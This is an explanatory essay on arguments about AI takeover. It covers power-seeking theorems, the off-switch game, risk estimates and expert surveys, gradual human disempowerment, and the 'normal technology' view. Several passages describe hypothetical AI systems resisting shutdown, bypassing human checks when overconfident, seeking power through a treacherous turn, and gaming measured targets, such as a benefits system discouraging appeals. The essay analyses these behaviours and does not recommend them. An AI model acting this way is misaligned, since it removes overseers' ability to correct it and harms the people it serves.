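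As Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot that plans well and whose only goal is to fetch coffee will treat a person walking toward its off switch as an obstacle, even if nobody programmed it to fear death. Similarly, a supermarket's ordering system whose only goal was full shelves would have a reason to prevent its own replacement. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a more extreme case, in which a machine assigned to prove a famous conjecture turns the planet, along with everyone on it, into computing equipment.

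Other researchers think this is anthropomorphism. They say humans want to survive because evolution selected for that desire, and machines have no such history. The coffee argument doesn't depend on that history, but it is weakened by the fact that usefulness comes in degrees. A robot with one cup to deliver gains a little by preventing people from switching it off and almost nothing by taking control of the building. A machine has good reason to resist only if its goal is ambitious and resistance takes little effort and is likely to succeed. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for very capable systems with open-ended goals, and applies much less to a system that does one small job and stops.

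### A theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace these competing intuitions with a proof. They used a standard model of decision-making, the *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states the world can be in and actions that move an agent from one state to another. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy collects more reward over time.

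They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power an agent has in some state *s*, they work out how well it could do from there under each of many reward functions, and take the average:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent has no control over it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

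Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. Having more options gives an agent more power, even when its goal is unspecified.

The main theorem concerns which actions are optimal for most reward functions. For example, a robot at a fork in a corridor can go left into a single room, where the door will lock behind it, or right to nine rooms, where it can settle in any one. The robot is very patient, so only the room where it ends up matters. If ten different rewards are randomly assigned to the ten rooms, the left-hand room has a one-in-ten chance of getting the highest reward, so the optimal policy is to go right in nine cases out of ten.

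If the left-hand room stands for "switched off", nine out of ten of these reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, though none of them explicitly rewards survival. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever the rewards on the cards, at least as many deals favor the side with more places to end up as favor the other side. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost on the left would end the game at once. For most reward functions, an optimal player doesn't go left, even though most of these functions are nothing like the game's real score.

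Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They are also frank about what the proof assumes:

- The agent follows an optimal policy. Real trained systems rarely do, even when they outperform humans.
- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
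- "Most" means most ways of dealing out the rewards, with every deal counting equally. Developers don't deal at random. They try to choose rewards that lead to good behavior.
- The theorem covers keeping one's own options open. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when this would disempower anyone else.

### Objections and replies

Two philosophers have questioned how much of Bostrom's conclusion such results support. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to do. Gallow found that such an agent leans toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more options later. But Gallow found no general tendency toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the tendencies that do exist support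 the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) raises five challenges to the leading power-seeking theorems. Seeking power in the theorems' technical sense is very different from disempowering humanity. It includes a Pac-Man player avoiding a ghost and a person choosing not to lock themselves in a cupboard.

Later work answers some of these objections. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that the agent need not be optimal, because a similar result holds for many decision-making procedures whose settings can easily be changed to point them at different outcomes. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar addressed the objection that training doesn't pick goals at random. They assumed that a trained agent has learned some goal that fits its training, and proved that under simplifying conditions it would still probably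 avoid shutdown in a new situation. A defender of Bostrom can also reply to Gallow that companies don't build agents with random desires. They build them to earn money, win contracts and make discoveries, and resources help with all of these.

None of the replies shows that a system that avoids shutdown would also take over. Turner has since gone further than most critics, and wrote of sometimes fantasizing about retracting the 2019 paper because it might mislead people into thinking that optimal policies help forecast how trained systems will behave. Turner's concern about trained systems seems right, but the theorem does refute the claim that a machine could resist shutdown only if somebody programmed it to want to live. Only experiments can show how often real models resist shutdown.

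### The off-switch game

Even if many goals give a machine a reason to protect itself, some goal might give it a reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to work out whether one does. Russell, a co-author, based his proposal for safer machines on the game.

A machine can take an action at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or *defer*, which means proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch. Its objective is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad.

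Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human always judges correctly.

| The machine's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring to the human gives a much better result than the alternatives, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The machine can learn what the human wants, at no loss, from whether the human uses the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

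The result changes if the machine is nearly certain and the human is fallible. Let the human judge wrongly 10% of the time, and let the machine be 98% sure that the action is good:

- Acting at once is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4.
- Deferring is worth 0.98 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.78.

The machine now bypasses the human. The human would block a good action about 9.8% of the time, for an average loss of 0.98, and would catch a bad one only 1.8% of the time, for an average gain of 0.36. With a human this fallible, the machine stops deferring once it is more than about 94.7% sure the action is good. At 98%, it would defer only to a human who errs less than about 4% of the time.

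When this machine acts without deferring to the human, it is still trying to do what is best for them, and sometimes it would be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident machine removes the human check when it is most useful. Suppose the machine is 98% sure of actions that turn out well only 60% of the time. Acting then yields −2 on average, whereas deferring to the same fallible human would have yielded 4.6.

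Other researchers have relaxed the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves it for any beliefs the machine might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a machine that knows things the human doesn't may sometimes avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. Yudkowsky has long objected that the incentive to defer is temporary. He argues that once a machine has learned all it can from people about what they want, it has no further reason to wait for their decisions, so the off switch won't help if the machine has learned the wrong thing.

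The game assumes that the machine wants what is best for the human. That is a large assumption for today's trained models, because the second premise of the takeover argument is that developers may fail to produce such a machine. Developers also can't directly set how uncertain a trained model is about human wishes, and the model may not weigh expected values at all. So researchers can't use the game to predict whether a particular model will accept shutdown. The game does show that resistance to shutdown doesn't follow from rationality alone, contrary to what some readers of the coffee argument assume. It also gives researchers reason to measure how well founded real models' confidence is and how poorly they rate human judgment.

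### Carlsmith's estimate

Each premise can be plausible even when all of them together are unlikely to be true. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2022) therefore gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The report estimates the risk of an *existential catastrophe*, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 2070.

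| Step, assuming those above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
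| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put the final figure at about 5% when the report first appeared in April 2021, and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022.

The breakdown lets people see which step they disagree about. Someone who thinks alignment will probably be very hard might raise the third number from 40% to 80%, which doubles the result to 10.3%. Lowering it to 10%, as someone might who expects ordinary engineering to mostly solve alignment, gives 1.3%. The first number looks low after five more years of progress, and raising it to 95% gives 7.5%.

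Small changes to the numbers also have a large combined effect. A slightly more worried person who adds ten percentage points to each of the first five numbers and rounds the last up to 100% gets 12.7%. A slightly less worried person who takes ten points off all six gets 1.6%. Few people could be confident that their estimate for any one step is accurate to within ten points, so this method can't be much more precise than an eightfold range.

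Yudkowsky has a more basic objection to such calculations, which is that they commit what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People who split an event into many stages tend to give each stage a moderate-sounding probability, so the product is small whatever the event is. Six stages at 70% each give 12%. They may also overlook routes to the outcome that aren't on their list. Carlsmith's list leaves out disasters in which people misuse AI or willingly hand over control. However, guessing the total probability in one step is hardly more reliable.

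### What surveys of experts found

For the most widely cited survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. They asked about half of them how probable it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that, on a separate question, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

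The other respondents received one of two variants of the extinction question. One added a limit of 100 years, and the other asked only about disasters resulting from humans' inability to control AI. The median answer to the second variant was 10%, twice the median for the general question. These medians are inconsistent, since AI can't be more likely to destroy humanity through loss of control than to destroy it at all. Respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so differences between the groups probably explain little of the gap. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

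Only about 15% of the invited researchers took part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics complained that concern with speculative futures distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk, that respondents were paid, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Its best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so a higher response rate among worried people can't explain the result. But this also means that many of the answers behind that 5% came from people who said they had hardly considered the question.

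AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and its *FAQ* listed the results as "coming soon". Several newer studies address related questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from May and June 2026 by AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts answered anonymously over three rounds.

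| Survey | What respondents estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Same survey | The same within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Same survey | The same through inability to control AI | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | By 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median expert: 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
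| University of Queensland, 2026 | Within five years, over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or global collapse of democracy and civil rights | Over 10% for 18 of 24 types of risk if nobody acts |

The newer numbers don't show whether experts have become more or less worried about a takeover, because none of them measures it. Terrorists using AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and an AI system could take control without killing anyone. The Queensland threshold is much lower, and a single cyberattack might meet it by costing $100 billion. In the 2026 forecasts, the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on the speed of AI progress. AI remains a capable assistant in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030 in the rapid one. The median expert thought a catastrophe by 2100 was about five times as likely in the rapid scenario.

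A researcher can also believe the risk is real without thinking about it much. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers for their single main worry, and only 3% named existential risk. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought the reverse. A researcher could give these answers and still put the chance of disaster at 5%. The answers date from the summer of 2024, before reasoning models appeared. The response rate was just 4%, according to AI Impacts, which runs the competing survey.

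Unfamiliarity with the argument may explain some of the disagreement. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea the third premise depends on.

### Personal estimates

Individual researchers' estimates, known as *p(doom)*, vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, puts it at 10–20%. Scribner reports that Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess".

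The estimates also differ in the outcomes, time periods and conditions they cover. In 2023, Bengio put the probability of AI turning out catastrophic at 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 10–25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger and Williams could agree about what will happen without regulation and differ only in how much regulation they expect.

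Estimates of the risk depend heavily on how it is defined. In 2023, the researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 46% beside Christiano's name, but that was the estimated chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI. In September 2026, Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

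Answers also vary widely depending on who is asked. When the organizers of a public event at Harvard on AI risk put a version of the 2023 question to their audience beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when researchers put the question to 241 language models, almost all named loss of control as the most likely cause. Their agreement adds very little evidence, since the models learned from text in which people make these guesses.

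Forecasters earn trust through a long record of accurate forecasts. When good weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, for example, it rains about 70% of the time. Nobody has such a record for the end of human control, because it has never happened, and if it does, there may be no chance to improve the next forecast. The surveys are therefore better evidence of opinion than of risk. As AI Impacts argues, they refute the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously.

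### Why a small probability might be enough

Many of those who worry about a takeover think it unlikely, but they argue for acting because the loss would be huge and permanent. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, not counting anyone who would have been born later. People can learn from most disasters and rebuild, but they couldn't recover from this one. Neil Thompson of MIT, who worked on the Queensland study, said that risks as large as its experts estimated would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation.

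Critics answer that multiplying a guess by an enormous number can justify almost anything. If a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction were enough to require precautions, people would have to guard against every disaster anyone could imagine. This is a good objection to arguments that rely on tiny probabilities, but 5% isn't tiny.

A stronger criticism is that delay also does harm. If AI would cure diseases, slowing it down means some people die who would have lived. Weighing that harm against the benefit of delay requires an estimate of how much a given measure would reduce the risk, which the surveys didn't cover. How precisely we need to know the risk also depends on the measure. Requiring developers to test whether a model resists shutdown is a small burden, and would be sensible whether the risk is 1% or 20%. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would be a much larger burden, and somebody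 who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably reject it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to make this calculation, because they think disaster is close to certain if anyone builds such a system. Their case for a ban depends on the four premises being true, and would be much weaker if the probability of disaster were small.

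## The view that humans would give up control by degrees

The takeover argument requires an AI system that resists correction and wins. Other researchers think people could lose control without such a contest, by delegating too much to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that the outcome could be catastrophic even if each AI system did what its owner asked, so solving misalignment would not be enough to remove the danger.

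People can delegate without giving up control. Airline passengers, for example, rely on pilots but remain free to take the train. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people no longer have meaningful influence over civilization's direction and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. People in that position could still be numerous and well off.

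### Why institutions serve people

Governments and markets serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions also serve people because they can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people healthy, educated and fairly cooperative. Nobody has ever seen a society without this second kind of influence, so it is hard to know how much depends on it.

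A state needs its population for money, force and consent. Rich countries raise about half of their tax revenue from income taxes and social contributions, which fall mostly on wages. Armies need recruits, and Britain extended the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after millions of them had served in the First World War. Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. In 1986 Philippine troops refused to attack the crowds in Manila, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled the country. If AI systems did most of the paid work, fought the wars and staffed the ministries, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens.

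Companies make what people with money will buy, and most people get their money from wages. If AI does the work more cheaply, that income goes to the owners of the machines, and companies gradually turn to serving those owners or other automated companies.

Culture has also depended on people, since an idea spread only if some human found it worth repeating. AI systems can now write songs and news reports and select which ones reach people. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the gradual loss of control begins with culture, because culture forms the values with which people govern the economy and the state. It presents social media as proof and asserts that recommendation algorithms have shifted election results. But the work it cites dates from 2014, and researchers still dispute the size of such effects.

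The closest real-world comparison is the *rentier state*, whose government gets more of its income from oil or minerals than from taxing its citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI usage, argues that such governments lose their incentive to look after people. The Gulf monarchies suggest a milder version, since many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say in government. Norway is a counterexample. It was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Political scientists disagree about how much harm oil does, but Norway suggests that institutions are more likely to survive if they are strong before the money arrives.

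### How the losses spread

If an AI system can do the same work for a tenth of the price, an employer has to pay ten times as much to keep people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which is mainly about chatbots distorting individual users' beliefs and choices, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone, so at first this may not look like a choice between people and machines. For example, an accountant with good AI tools could take over the clients of five accountants without them, which would look like a gain in productivity. Some years later, the remaining accountant could be the slowest part of the process, and a firm that waits for a human signature would lose business to one that doesn't. AI developers and states face similar pressure from their rivals.

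People normally use one institution to correct another. When factories polluted rivers, for example, voters demanded laws. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this fails if the institutions weaken together. Companies that need few workers can spend more of their profits on lobbying, and a government that depends on those companies for revenue will be reluctant to regulate them. Voters might object, but by then they may be getting their news and advice from the same companies' AI systems.

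### A benefits office

A public agency that decides disability benefit claims might receive 2,400 a week and employ 120 caseworkers, each of whom can decide 20 a week.

| Year | How the agency decides claims | Caseworkers | Share of claims they could decide without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI recommends and a caseworker decides | 120 | 100% |
| 3 | The AI's recommendation takes effect unless a caseworker objects within two days | 120 | Nearly 100%, after some practice |
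| 6 | AI decides, and caseworkers hear appeals | 15 | 12.5% |
| 10 | AI decides both claims and appeals | 0 | 0% |

Until the job cuts that follow year 3, the director can restore human decisions with a memo and a few weeks of practice. By year 6, restoring them takes much longer. If each experienced caseworker can train two others at a time, and training takes 18 months, the 15 caseworkers become 45 after 18 months and 135 after three years.

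If the agency switched off the AI immediately, its 15 caseworkers would decide 300 claims a week, and the backlog would grow by 2,100 a week. After three years about 280,000 claims would be waiting, more than two years' worth, even if the caseworkers spent no time teaching. It would be more sensible to leave the AI running while new people were trained. But then the agency would have to pay them to learn work that the AI was already doing, and justify the expense to the finance ministry.

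By year 10 nobody will be left to teach, other departments will have adapted their records to the system, and legislators may have rewritten the benefit rules to suit it. Paul Christiano described a similar problem on the scale of a civilization in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done. AI systems would then be doing almost everything in the world, and they would not want people to reverse the change.

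The job cuts would follow three years of good results, and the director might well get a bonus, so the cuts probably wouldn't feel like a turning point.

### When the measurements look good

The agency's results might look better than they are. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argued that machine learning is much better at achieving goals people can measure quickly, because it can try a vast number of strategies and keep the ones that score well. For instance, reducing reported crime is easier than reducing crime. If the benefits office rewarded its AI system for having few successful appeals, the system could learn to write refusal letters so discouraging that hardly anyone appealed. The director would see fewer successful appeals and conclude that decisions had improved.

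Officials would catch the first such tricks and choose better measures. Christiano expected this to work for a while, until the systems became too complicated for humans to reason about. People would then have to rely on more AI to correct them, and that AI would be trained on measures with faults of their own. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that most people already don't understand how or why most things happen, and trust that there is some reason. Today they can usually assume that some other human understands these things.

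One objection is that a system able to run a ministry should also be able to follow an instruction such as "be fair to claimants", even though nobody can measure fairness precisely. Today's models follow vague instructions fairly well, so the gap between what people want and what they can measure may matter less than it seemed to in 2019. But if a model only appears to follow the instruction, it is misaligned, and the argument that humans would give up control gradually starts to overlap with the argument that AI would take it.

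Christiano expected passive and active loss of control to merge, with the first making the second much easier. In the second half of the post, some trained systems seek influence. They make something like Bostrom's treacherous turn once society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover from many systems failing at once. Military leaders might then issue an order and find that it isn't carried out.

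### How much people have delegated so far

AI companies have delegated much of their own work to AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed before accepting. A year later Dario Amodei said that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, but that a company in its position usually needs just as many engineers, who concentrate on the hardest parts and on supervising the AI. These figures don't measure how much control people have kept. People could write a tenth of the code and still make all the important decisions, or write half of it and approve the rest unread. It would be more useful to know how often they reject the AI's work and whether they could still do it themselves.

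Chin and colleagues describe a company that partly reversed its delegation to AI. In 2024, the payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. The assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Klarna's workforce shrank, and the service got worse, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive conceded that the cuts had gone too far, and the company started hiring again. Klarna could rehire because plenty of people still knew how to do the work. Rehiring would have been much harder if every other company had made the same cuts ten years earlier.

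People can lose skills even while they remain in their jobs. Chin and colleagues cite three randomized trials in which people worked on fractions or reading questions with an AI assistant until the researchers withdrew it without warning. In the fraction test, these people solved 57% of the problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73%. A Polish study found that experienced endoscopists detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics adopted AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them may explain the drop.

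People can lose a skill without losing control. Few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, as Chin and colleagues point out, but matches have made people better at lighting fires. The loss matters when people need the skill to check the tool or to manage without it. Managing without a tool is harder if everyone relies on the same few suppliers. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025, so a fault at one of them could affect many companies at once.

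An AI's formal title is weak evidence that humans have given up control. Albania appointed an AI chatbot called Diella as a government minister in 2025, but the prime minister can still dismiss it.

### Ownership, votes and new jobs

Many people doubt that humans would lose control while they still owned the machines and elected the government. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of company that AI agents could run, answers the worry that such companies would come to control much of the economy by arguing that humans would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could also tax AI and give the money to people who lost their jobs. This might do less economic harm than taxing wages, because workers may respond to a wage tax by choosing more leisure, which an AI system may have no use for.

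Pensioners are good evidence for this view. Most of them do no paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners live among workers who pay for their pensions and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows how a government would treat its voters if almost none of them did paid work.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution would make people more dependent on the state just when the state needed them least. A tax on AI usage has the same weakness, because it would maintain public revenue as wages shrank but leave the government dependent on AI much as a rentier state depends on oil. *Position* therefore urges legislators to pass the tax before governments lose their reason to care. Share ownership has limits too, because shares are worth only what courts will enforce. Christiano also imagined investors whose advisers manipulate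 them into thinking their money is having an effect.

Votes and law have worked against automated decisions before. Between 2013 and 2019 the Dutch authorities used AI to flag benefit claims as high-risk, and they wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in 2021. But this success came years after the first families had lost their money, and it depended on people outside the agency who could understand what had gone wrong and had the standing to challenge it.

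Automation has often created human jobs as well. The number of bank tellers in the US rose for decades after cash machines arrived, because each branch needed fewer tellers and banks opened more branches. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI could learn the new jobs too, whereas earlier machines took over particular tasks and left the rest to people. This reply is strong only if AI comes to match people at nearly everything. People may always prefer human nurses, priests and football players. Those jobs would give people an income, but perhaps not much influence over a government that could run without their work.

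*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stopped while institutions still needed many people, those people would keep much of their influence. The assumption has held so far, but the argument depends on it.

The gradual phase might also be short. In the comments on Christiano's *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a partial loss of control would not last. In his view, people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align later systems better and undo most of the damage. If they had already lost the power to do so, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. Christiano agreed that the gradual phase could be brief, perhaps about a year, and thought people would more likely than not avoid catastrophe. But he considered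 the phase important because it included people's last chances to change the outcome.

### How separate choices add up

In the gradual account, people make most of the important decisions. A director signs the contract, a minister approves the job cuts, and claimants choose the faster service. Arthur Samuel, who insisted in 1960 that machines have no will of their own, could have accepted almost all of this account. Preventing this outcome means changing what people decide, since there may be no misbehaving machine to fix.

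Giving up control by degrees could lead to a result that nobody would choose. Chin and colleagues describe humans losing control through many local decisions to delegate to AI, which are often rational. Suppose 100 agencies can each save $1 million a year by letting their experts go. Each agency that does so shrinks the country's supply of experts and raises every agency's expected losses from a future AI failure by $20,000 a year. An agency gains $980,000 a year from its own cut, after its share of the added losses. But if all 100 make the cut, each saves $1 million a year and adds $2 million to its expected losses, so every agency is worse off even though each director made a sound decision for their own agency.

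A director who sees this coming can't prevent it alone, because keeping one agency's experts doesn't stop the other 99 from cutting theirs. The agencies need a common rule before the experts are gone. Christiano doubted there would be a clear moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while.

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have, and they want societies to limit AI's influence and strengthen people's own. Chin and colleagues suggest that organizations treat AI systems somewhat like new employees, promoting them gradually and demoting them if they do badly, and keep a plan for doing the work without them. In the benefits office, caseworkers might decide a tenth of the claims with the AI switched off. That would keep 12 caseworkers in practice and preserve their knowledge,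 but the agency would still need more than three years to train enough people to replace the AI. Keeping 40 caseworkers, enough for a third of the claims, would cut the training time to 18 months. The agency would have to defend the expense every year, even in years when the AI worked well.

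## The view that people can keep control of AI

The takeover argument and the gradual one both assume that people will fail to limit the power of AI systems, or will stop trying. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can limit it, mostly with familiar methods. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and argue that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

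In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet. They expect it to redefine work as thoroughly as the Industrial Revolution did, but they reject the idea of AI as a separate species that determines its own future. They describe what they consider the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. They also leave out military AI, which is a large omission because armed forces may have strong reasons to give AI systems power.

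### Capability and power

A *capability* is something an AI system can do. Narayanan and Kapoor define *power* as the ability to modify one's environment. A model could answer any question about banking and still be unable to move money unless somebody connects it to an account or it breaks into one. The Ezra Klein Show titled its October 2026 interview with Narayanan *Intelligence Isn't Power*, which summarizes the argument fairly.

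If growing capability leads to growing power, and growing power leads to loss of control, people can intervene at either step. They can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, or make sure that powerful systems don't act against human interests. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about limiting power, so they work on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about limiting power and doubt that anyone should rely heavily on alignment.

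Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they think AI should be compared with people who use AI. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where a computer's speed is decisive. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of humans at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the error comes from chance. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In some tests of AI persuasion, the most a participant could lose was a £20 bonus, which would go to charity. Success in such a test is weak evidence that a model could talk an engineer into something dangerous.

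Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress toward superintelligence, objected that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant people with training, data and computers, not unaided human brains, and that these forecasters will improve as AI does.

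This answer works as long as the people in the team contribute something. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will become better than humans at everything they can do, including managing other AIs. If it does, the people in a team with AI would have only as much control as the AI let them keep.

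### Why capable AI spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI's effects will arrive over decades, which would give people time to notice and correct problems. They separate several stages that forecasts often treat as one. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give examples of each stage and of what slows it.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
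|---|---|---|
| Invention | A better language model | Researchers crowd around a few popular ideas |
| Products | A code editor built on the model | Making it safe and reliable enough for real work |
| Early adoption | Individuals use it to make simple apps | People take time to learn new tools |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user becomes common | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

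Electric power is their main historical example. Factory owners gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central generating station. The gains came once they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

About 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But Narayanan estimated that people used generative AI for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Those figures date from 2024 and usage has grown since, but the economic part of the prediction was still holding up well in 2026. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agreed that AI was affecting the labor market slowly, citing average economic growth, US unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even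 in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. In November the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a conference of historians that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

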